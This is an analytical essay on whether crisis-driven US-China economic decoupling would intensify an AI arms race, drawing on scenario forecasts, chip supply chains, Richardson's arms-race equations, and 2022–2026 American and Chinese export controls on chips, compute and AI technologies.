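# Whether Economic Decoupling in a Crisis Would Intensify the AI Arms Race Between the United States and China

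## The argument and the background it needs

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete with each other but also depend on each other. Chinese firms want chips that American firms design, American manufacturers need minerals that Chinese firms refine, and researchers and published findings move between the two countries. Economic decoupling means deliberately cutting such flows of goods, technology, data, people or money. In crisis decoupling, both sides do this suddenly because they fear war or economic collapse.

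Would crisis decoupling intensify an AI arms race between the two countries? Rivals are in such a race when each speeds up the building or fielding of AI mainly because the other is doing so. The race intensifies when a rival's behaviour causes more effort, speed or secrecy, or more neglect of safety. The argument for answering yes has five premises:

1. A severe crisis leads both governments to cut the flows of goods, data and researchers between them.
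2. The cuts remove a restraint on rivalry, because each side has less left to lose by provoking the other.
3. The cuts leave each side less able to see what the other has, so each plans for the worst.
4. Armed forces, intelligence services and police spend more on AI.
5. The firms they buy from lose the inputs, customers and knowledge that they need to invent.

The conclusion is that the race becomes more intense and yields less invention.

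The whole argument depends on premise 1. The prediction of a more intense race also draws on premises 2, 3 and 4, but it could hold even if one of those three were false. Apart from premise 1, the prediction of less invention depends only on premise 5. The two predictions are compatible, since two governments could double their spending on military AI and still get fewer new ideas. Premises 4 and 5 are in some tension, though, because a firm that loses its foreign customers and wins a large defence contract may end up with more money for research than before.

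One could also accept premise 1 and conclude that decoupling would slow the race. China might run short of the chips it needs to keep pace, or both economies might become too poor to spend freely on AI.

Causation may also run the other way. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, warned that the growing integration of commercial AI firms into national defence could create distrust between states and accelerate decoupling. If so, the spending in premise 4 helps cause the cuts in premise 1, and a rise in military AI spending alongside decoupling would be weak evidence that decoupling caused the spending.

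### Where the argument came from

Parts of the argument are older than the COVID-19 pandemic. The New Statesman (2019) reported the venture capitalist Ian Hogarth's prediction of "AI nationalism", in which states shape their national policies around AI and compete over it. In 2020 Tirso Virgós, writing for the Spanish business school ESADE, asked whether the pandemic would weaken the incentives to cooperate and turn AI competition into a zero-sum race, in which any gain for one side is a loss for the other.

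Virgós thought that the search for a vaccine favoured cooperation, because every country would gain from finding one. The danger would come afterwards, when the first country to build good systems for predicting outbreaks or tracing infections would protect its own economy and could export the technology. As countries blamed each other for the virus, governments would shield their AI start-ups, turn away foreign investment and promote national champions, which would make the race more confrontational. This is an early version of the argument, but it has no role for military buyers, and the prize that intensifies the race is public-health technology.

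In Project Syndicate's *Is China Winning the AI Race?* (2020), Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison treated the pandemic as a test of the United States and China. The full text, reprinted in The ASEAN Post, describes how China locked down the 60 million people of Hubei province and used algorithms to track movement and scale up testing. They concluded that China was already a full peer of the United States in commercial and military AI. They still wanted the two countries to cooperate where neither could protect itself alone, and their longer essay for Harvard's Belfer Center raised the dangers of an "unconstrained AI arms race". Their alarm poses a problem for premise 3 because it came from seeing what China could do.

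June Park, a political economist, argued in Open Asia's *What COVID-19 Reveals* that the pandemic would accelerate both decoupling and "tech wars" in AI. Park presented these as two effects of one crisis, but the five-premise argument depends on the stronger claim that decoupling intensifies the race.

*Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) appears to be the fullest early statement of the argument. Catherine Aiken and Michael Page worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and wrote the piece for Foretell, CSET's crowd-forecasting project. One of the three worlds, "Domestic & Securitized", combines a lasting global slump with conflicts in the South China Sea and an almost complete decoupling of the US and Chinese economies. In this world, fewer skilled people cross borders, and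 private funding for AI start-ups and basic research has dried up while American defence funding has grown. AI research has also become less open, partly because defence grants restrict publication.

That scenario includes premises 1 and 4 and much of premise 5. It lacks premise 2 because rising tension causes the decoupling, but the decoupling does not worsen the tension in return. Two months later, *An Isolated China in a Globalized World* (Barker, 2020) came closer to premise 2. In Barker's scenario, also written for Foretell, foreign firms move their supply chains out of China. The Chinese government then relies less on Western markets, so it has fewer reasons for restraint and threatens force more often. However, Barker was writing about territorial disputes and the isolation of one country by many.

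*COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020) supports premise 4. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, imagined firms building surveillance systems for governments to make up for business they had lost in the slump. The rest of his scenario counts against premise 5, because in it security demand helps firms innovate, at least in the technology that the security services want. Wide use of surveillance in China produces larger datasets, which lead to better systems, and this success attracts talented people and strong companies.

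Respondents to the survey in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* (2021) also expected military demand to grow, with the Pentagon's contracts with the five largest technology companies running well above their past trend. They considered Chinese military aggression the most important factor in the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley, and such aggression could raise spending whether or not the two countries kept trading.

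The clearest early account of the loss of invention in premise 5 is a December 2020 CSET scenario by Saif Khan and Michael Page. They wrote that if the United States and its allies stopped selling China both advanced chips and the machines for making them, the world's chip supply chain would split in two. Western firms would lose Chinese revenue and spend less on research, and chip innovation would slow everywhere. China's economic, technological and military development would also suffer, so the scenario is also a starting point for the view that decoupling slows the race. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, described a wider loss at a Council on Foreign Relations event, saying that talent and investment flowed between the two countries' AI industries and that severing those ties would damage American innovation.

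ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, estimated that a one-time full decoupling could cut the American semiconductor industry's research spending by about 24 percent, or $14 billion. The estimate covers chipmakers and does not by itself show that the damage would reach the companies that sell AI to armies and police forces.

Foretell also tried to find out which of its worlds was on the way. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, broke each scenario into measurable indicators and asked the crowd, about 1,000 registered forecasters and most of them graduate students, to predict the indicators. They then calculated how far each forecast departed from the past trend:

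trend departure = (difference between the crowd's forecast and the historical projection) ÷ (width of the projection's confidence interval)

The crowd forecast that trade between the United States and China in 2021 would be $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. Averaging this with the figures for visas, public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace gave a score of 0.6 for rising tension. Defence spending on AI research scored 0.2, a small departure in the direction that "Domestic & Securitized" required. But commercial investment in AI also scored 0.2 upwards, which favoured a different world, "Tense Economic-Security Balance", in which tension rises while the AI industry thrives. The scores are not probabilities, and Page and colleagues considered the contest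 between the two worlds close.

The AI industry thrived after the pandemic began. Hwang (2020), in *The Impact of COVID-19 on the ML Research Field*, had listed a collapse in AI research, a change in its priorities and a boom as possible results of the pandemic. By 2026, Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* was describing a "century-defining" construction of AI infrastructure. The pandemic was a severe crisis, but the AI slump in Aiken and Page's scenario did not follow, so the years since 2020 are a poor test of the whole chain of premises.

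### How AI models and AI chips are made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is built on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, developers feed the network huge quantities of text and other data. The network predicts the next piece of data, and software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make similar errors less likely. This process repeats across many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming problems. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also requires chips and electricity.

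*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the competition into compute, models and applications. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run models. Applications are the uses of those models, from internet search to weapons. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) gives a longer list of what limits progress. It includes computing power, the number of advanced chip factories and of the machines inside them, electricity, and capital markets' capacity to finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years. It also includes elite engineers and data scientists, who number only in the hundreds according to the paper.

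Decoupling would affect some of these inputs more than others. Chips and many researchers have to cross borders, while each country generates its own electricity and already has a great deal of training data on domestic servers.

Making an advanced AI chip involves several countries. An American company, most often Nvidia, designs it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it in a factory called a fab, where machines build up layers of microscopic circuitry on a disc of silicon. The most delicate step is lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Japanese and American companies sell much of the other equipment, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

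China can design chips and runs many fabs, but it has depended on foreign companies to equip them. CSET pointed out that China's most advanced fabs could not run consistently without continual servicing by the foreign companies that supplied the tools. A cut-off would therefore affect existing fabs as well as planned ones. American export controls, which ban the sale of listed technology or require a license for it, already restrict China's access to advanced chips and equipment.

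At the bottom of the supply chain, the United States depends on China. Rhodium Group describes a Chinese "chokehold" on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries. The raw materials go into almost every stage of electronics production, including chipmaking, and the magnets and batteries go into robots, drones and vehicles. These are chokepoints, stages of a supply chain with so few suppliers that one government can block them. The American position in advanced chips is also vulnerable, because it relies on manufacturers and sole suppliers across Asia and Europe. Rhodium Group judges China to be the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all the layers of AI technology, from minerals to applications. In a decoupling, the United States would need its allies to stay on its side.

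### Where American and Chinese models stand

In December 2026 American models lead, and the best Chinese open-weight models are about three months behind. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so users can download it and run it on their own machines. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the gap from scores on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months behind the frontier.

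The lag depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day for each day without a better open-weight model. Lags at release are easier to compare. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, was 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The gap at release has been shrinking, though this trend is based on only three models.

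Percentage estimates of the gap vary more. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had fallen to about 3 percent, from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. It also cited Stanford University's AI Index, which had put the gap at only 2.7 percent in March. Kimi is about 8 percent below the leader on Raschka's figures. These measures use different tests and cannot be combined into a single series, but all of them place the two countries close together.

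Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are almost the only companies competing at the American frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, so it is possible to build a competitive model without American hardware. Doing so is still harder. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers have to spend time adapting their models. Chinese developers also have much less total compute than American ones.

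All these comparisons use publicly released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the actual gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller than three months. Published weights and open access to models let each side test the other's work directly. Premise 3 concerns what each side would assume if a crisis ended that access.

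## What an AI arms race is and how to tell whether it intensifies

An arms race has three parts: states that regard each other as rivals, an unusually rapid build-up on each side, and a reaction by each side to what the other builds. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) distinguishes a narrow use of the phrase, in which states compete to increase the quantity or quality of their weapons and troops, from a broad use, in which "arms race" is a metaphor for any competition between states that each fear falling behind. The five-premise argument uses a meaning between these two. It includes civilian AI as well as weapons, but only where the rival's progress is the main reason for the speed of the build-up.

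Commercial competition can look like an arms race, but the rivals are companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. An American company hurrying to release a model before an American competitor would hurry even if China built nothing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that goes further, describing the existing race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as mostly among US-based companies. AGI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans.

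An arms race is unusually fast compared with ordinary military modernisation. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, whose 2021 test Kot cites, looks for abnormal growth in the military spending of both countries, as in the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Scharre found that spending on military AI was far below that level, and in a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. But according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. This growth is abnormal, but the budget line is very small, and without comparable Chinese figures the increase does not establish a race.

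Countries competing to adopt AI widely are often not reacting to each other, because a country that uses AI to run its hospitals and factories better gains from doing so whatever its rival does. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications.

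People can also race when they have no good reason to. The AI Impacts blog compares this to chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. A mistaken race still counts as a race here because it uses up the same money and carries the same dangers.

### Three races that decoupling could affect differently

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five AI races between the United States and China (cited in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Three contests matter most for decoupling because each depends on different goods.

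One race is to build the most capable model. It depends on advanced chips and the foreign machines that make them, so a cut-off would hurt China more than the United States, at least at first.

Another is the race to field military AI, meaning to equip armed forces with working systems. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) argues that success depends on drone factories, AI and its infrastructure, training data from real combat, and the political ability to overcome entrenched interests. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. The Pentagon's plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. Most of the Chinese drones are presumably civilian, so the totals indicate industrial capacity rather than the size of arsenals. China also lacks combat data because it has not fought a war since 1979. Still, a break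 in trade could hurt the United States more in this race, because drones need batteries and magnets, and China dominates the supply of both.

In the race for economic adoption, the leader is the country whose businesses use AI most and whose technology other countries buy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. Decoupling would close each country's market to the other's products and move the contest to third countries. Adoption at home could continue much as before.

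A single crisis could therefore slow the race to the most capable model and speed up the race to field military AI.

### Signs of intensification

Spending is the easiest sign of a more intense arms race to count, but most American spending on AI is private, and companies invest to beat each other and earn profits. A rise in spending is evidence that the race has intensified if it follows a move by the rival country and exceeds what investors had already planned.

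Release speed has a similar problem. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes a case in which a release in one country drew a reaction in the other. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, which showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1. Sacks then cited R1 as proof that President Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's rules on AI. The lag between the two countries' models does not measure speed, because it can shrink when Chinese companies accelerate or when American companies slow down.

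Signs of greater secrecy would be fewer published methods, fewer open-weight models and restrictions on researchers' travel. Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, yet Chinese companies still publish the weights of their best models. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that secrecy and technology controls are still less extensive than in the nuclear arms race.

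Skipped safety work includes shorter testing, weaker rules and the early use of unreliable systems. In several formal models of AI races, rivals skip safety work to move faster. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who called for accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of advanced models and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

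Stated motives can be unreliable evidence, however. Niall Ferguson also cites a report that Sacks's opposition caused the postponement. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the arms-race story survives partly because it serves companies that want less oversight. If those companies would have defeated a safety rule anyway, its defeat does not show that the race has intensified.

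Hostile measures are meant to hold the rival back, and include export controls, blacklists, cyberattacks and sabotage. They are the clearest sign that one country is reacting to the other, because their targets are explicit. The United States, for example, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not freely sell to, and China has built similar lists.

The signs can move in opposite directions, and under the last two American administrations they did. Biden's government sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022 and also required AI companies to report on safety. Trump's government rescinded the reporting rules and loosened some chip controls, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, so one measure of hostility fell while neglect of safety rose. The signs could also diverge in a crisis. Greater secrecy would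 reduce public releases even if laboratories were working faster, and a slump could cut spending while increasing the temptation to save money on testing. Because such changes can offset each other, an average of all five signs could stay flat even when the changes are large and dangerous.

### The security dilemma and dual-use technology

The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why one country would react to another's AI even if neither planned to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis set it out in a 1978 article. No higher authority protects states, and no state can be sure of another's intentions. When one arms itself for defence, its neighbour cannot rule out an attack and arms too. The first state then feels less safe than before, and both have spent more without becoming safer.

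AI worsens the dilemma because it is dual-use, meaning the same technology has civilian and military applications. A tank is visibly a weapon, but the same AI model could plan deliveries for a retailer or an army, and a rival cannot tell from the chips which use its owner intends. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors checking military AI would also need access to a country's economic secrets.

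Kot uses "dual-use distinguishability" to mean how easily a state can tell military from civilian use. When distinguishability is low, an aggressive state can hide military work inside civilian companies, and a peaceful state cannot convincingly show that it isn't doing so. A worried rival may then treat all of the other side's AI as military.

China's technological rise greatly alarms the United States, yet Taiwan has dominated advanced chipmaking for years without alarming it, so technology is only part of the explanation. Kot attributes the difference to how far a government can direct private companies and to civil-military integration, meaning how far the armed forces and civilian industry share technology, staff and factories. The more a government controls its companies and the more those companies work with the military, the less a foreign observer can trust claims that a technology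 is civilian.

Kot tests this idea on American export controls. Since the 1990s the United States had approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused sales that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. Officials lost confidence in this distinction as the Chinese government drew companies and the armed forces closer together, and the October 2022 controls restricted sales of advanced chips to the whole country. The history fits the theory, but Kot acknowledges that it is a single case. It also has competing explanations. For example, hawkish officials may have gained influence over those who favoured trade.

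The same reasoning applies to the United States. American AI companies that once refused defence work increasingly accept it, and Chinese planners have regarded the American defence industry as a threat since the late 1990s. A crisis that pushed more companies towards military customers would make each country's civilian AI look more military to the other. Premise 4 of the argument would then strengthen premise 3.

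The response to a dual-use threat also differs from an ordinary arms build-up because the rivals depend on each other for supplies, so a frightened state can cut off the other's chips or minerals as well as build up its own arms. Scholars disagree about whether an export control is defensive, because it keeps technology out of a rival's weapons, or offensive, because it damages the rival's industry. The state that imposes the control can sincerely see it as defensive while the target sees it as offensive. In that case, decoupling results from the dilemma and also creates a new reason for fear.

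Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states do not know what their rivals can do, so a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow, secretive one. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because companies already cut corners to keep up. Decoupling in a crisis would be bad on either view if it made the race both faster and more secret.

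### Richardson's equations

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson expressed action and reaction as a pair of equations. Let x be one country's level of arms and y its rival's. In the simplest version, the two countries are alike:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The term dx/dt is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. Three things determine it:

- **k** is the reaction to the rival. The more arms the rival has, the faster the country builds.
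- **a** is economic drag. Existing arms cost money to maintain, so the more a country has, the harder it is to add to them.
- **g** is standing grievance, which leads a country to arm even against a rival that has nothing.

The race settles when neither side's arms are changing. Setting dx/dt to zero with x equal to y gives 0 = kx − ax + g, so that

x = g ÷ (a − k)

This level exists only if drag (a) is greater than reaction (k). Otherwise, each increase in arms provokes another at least as strong as the economy's resistance to it, and arms grow without limit.

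Suppose g = 1, a = 1 and k = 0.5. Arms settle at 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If a crisis raises fear and k becomes 0.8, arms settle at 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. If the same crisis also damages both economies and raises a to 1.5, arms settle at 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, below the original level of 2. A country with no armed rival would settle at g ÷ a, so the rivalry causes any arms above that level.

| Case | k | a | Arms settle at | With no armed rival | Caused by the rivalry |
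|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| More fear | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| More fear and more drag | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China. They show that if grievance stays the same, the outcome depends on whether k or a increases more. Arms rise if k does and fall if a does. Premises 2 and 3 imply that k would increase, because countries with less to lose and less information should react more strongly to each other. The view that decoupling would slow the race depends on an increase in a, because scarce chips and poorer economies make each advance more expensive.

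But grievance may change. In the last row of the table, g would have to rise from 1 to above 1.4 for arms to exceed their original level. A blockade or a financial collapse that each side blamed on the other might raise it that much.

The damage may also be unequal. Suppose fear raises k to 0.8 in both countries but drag rises to 1.5 in only one. The damaged country settles at about 2.1 and its rival at about 2.7, so both have more arms than before the crisis. The damaged country builds more because it is reacting to a rival that can still afford to build. A cut-off that hurts only China would therefore do less to slow the race than one that hurts both sides.

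The model treats arms as one quantity, although the three AI races can diverge, and it has no term for safety. It also assumes that countries respond mechanically to what they see, without bargaining or thinking ahead.

### Whether China is racing

All of this assumes that the two countries react to each other. The American side has often declared an intent to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists several examples, including a congressional commission's call for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's AI Action Plan, which calls winning the race "imperative". Rendall and colleagues argue, however, that a government fully committed to racing would hardly have allowed H200 chips to go to China.

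The evidence that China is racing is weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, disputes it in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. In another work, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to The Wire China, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and its top leaders have not made it a national priority. Citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats.

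The most specific evidence comes from an article in Transformer, though it draws on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh and so is not independent support. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need.

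The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies spend much less than American ones: Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Low spending has two possible explanations, which lead to opposite predictions. Chinese companies may not want to race (a small k in Richardson's terms), or they may want to but lack the chips (a large a). Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for companies with so few advanced chips and so little capital. The government's failure to pool the chips it does have points towards a small k. Public documents are weaker evidence, since a government that was racing in secret would not announce it.

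Some critics accept the sceptics' point about AGI but still believe that a serious contest exists. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real but questions whether it has a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage. Charles Ferguson hardly discusses AGI and argues that AI-controlled drones are already changing the balance of power. His evidence shows that military AI matters and that China is well placed to build it. It is weaker evidence that the United States and China are reacting to each other, because his examples of rapid adaptation come from the war between Ukraine and Russia, and he criticises the Pentagon for reacting too slowly.

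The evidence from 2026 suggests that the race to superintelligence is one-sided and that the contest in military AI is real but only partly driven by the two countries reacting to each other. China openly pursues the contest in AI adoption for its own economic reasons.

A one-sided race can become two-sided. Arbel and Tokson argue that treating AI as a race creates the security dilemma that people use the idea of a race to describe, because each side reads the other's investment as a sign of aggression. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American government published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that the document made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

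Richardson's equations illustrate how much this could matter. With g and a still at 1, if the United States reacts strongly to China (k = 0.8) and China barely reacts to the United States (k = 0.1), American arms settle at about 2.0 and Chinese arms at about 1.2. If a crisis then led China to react as strongly as the United States does, both would settle at 5, even though the values of k, g and a for the United States had not changed.

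## What decoupling cuts and what a crisis changes

In premise 1, a severe crisis causes the cuts. By December 2026, both governments had already restricted some flows of goods, data and researchers without a severe crisis, while much ordinary trade continued. Evidence for the premise would therefore have to show that a crisis makes the cuts larger or faster.

### Decoupling and related policies

A recession or a closed port can reduce trade as much as deliberate decoupling does, but the trade usually returns when the economy recovers or the port reopens.

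De-risking is narrower than decoupling. A government that de-risks removes only the dependencies it considers dangerous. For example, it might find a second supplier of magnets while its citizens go on buying Chinese clothes. Containment means limiting a rival's power. Cutting trade is one way to do this, but a government can also build alliances or sell to the rival on restrictive terms. A government can also decouple purely to protect itself.

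An embargo is a legal ban on trade with a country. A government usually imposes one to change the target's behaviour and can lift it in a day. Decoupling can be harder to reverse because companies build new factories and sign new suppliers, and lifting a ban does not undo those investments.

Rerouting can look like decoupling in trade statistics. If a Vietnamese factory assembles Chinese components for American customers, direct trade between the United States and China falls, but a break with China would still stop the factory.

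### Which flows, who cuts them and how fast

How soon a cut does damage depends on what it stops. An AI chip works for years, so a ban on sales keeps a country's stock of compute from growing but does not shrink it at once. Rented compute disappears when the owner ends the contract. Factories use up minerals and chemicals continuously, and chipmaking machines need regular servicing, so losing those supplies or that servicing soon affects existing production. Researchers who go home take their knowledge with them.

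The buyer's government can also cut off trade, and so can companies acting on their own. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes how the Chinese government tries to do without American chips to make the country self-reliant. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024.

Gradual decoupling takes years and usually gives warning, whereas crisis decoupling takes days or weeks. Nothing between 2022 and 2026 fully qualifies as crisis decoupling, although the 2025 confrontation over tariffs and rare earths came close before it ended in a truce.

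| Flow | State in December 2026 | Who restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | American officials judge sales of H200-class chips to China case by case and normally refuse faster ones | Mainly the United States |
| Compute rented outside China | Large rentals to Chinese companies require an American license | United States |
| Chipmaking machines and advanced memory | Controls cover the most advanced types | United States and some allies |
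| Critical minerals | Trade continues; China restricted some exports in 2025 and eased the limits under the truce | China |
| AI models and know-how | Open-weight models still cross the border; China has proposed controls on 23 AI technologies | Mainly China |
| Data | Transfers of some sensitive data face restrictions | Both |
| Researchers | Travel continues, with screening and official discouragement | Both |
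| Capital | American rules bar some investments in Chinese AI and chips; China requires registration before foreigners take control of listed technologies | Both |
| Ordinary goods | Trade continues directly and through third countries | Both, mainly through tariffs |

### American controls on chips and compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. BIS later summarised them as covering advanced computing chips, computers containing those chips, and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 BIS reinforced the limits on buying and making advanced chips, and in December 2024 it added controls on the fast memory that AI processors use.

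In January 2025, at the end of Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licenses for chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term expansion of controls since 2022, though it came "in fits and starts".

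One of the reversals concerned Nvidia's H200. BIS used to deny licenses to sell such chips to China by default, but on 15 January 2026 it began judging each application on its merits under a new rule (Federal Register, 2026). The rule covers chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), which combines the speed of a chip's calculations with their precision.

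The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. It may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. These conditions were meant partly to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so the policy is a form of containment that works through trade.

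Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres outside China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts this. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

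According to Morrison Foerster, compute counts as significant above 12 million TPP, whether at one data centre or across several linked ones. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. That is enough for small projects but not for training a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

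The rule also requires a license to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to get a foreign fab to make advanced chips for them. BIS warned that it would consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

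Rhodium Group calls this rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. It came a few days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and shortly after leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to its Entity List. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Commerce Department, wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release (2026). Domestic politics appears to have determined the timing more than any new Chinese threat did, which is evidence against a severe international crisis being the usual cause of such measures.

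### China's proposed controls

China has its own list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. On 16 October 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to the list, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times lists several of them in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited exports would include the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. Exporters of designs for some advanced AI chips and flash memory would need permission.

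The Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that the vast majority of AI technologies could still leave the country freely under the controls. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, but installing one on their own computers would count as an export. Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt.

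Easier licensing would apply to new open-source releases, data centres that Chinese companies run abroad, and chip designs that they send to foreign fabs. The ministry evidently wants Chinese designers to keep using those fabs, a route that the American rule narrowed a month later.

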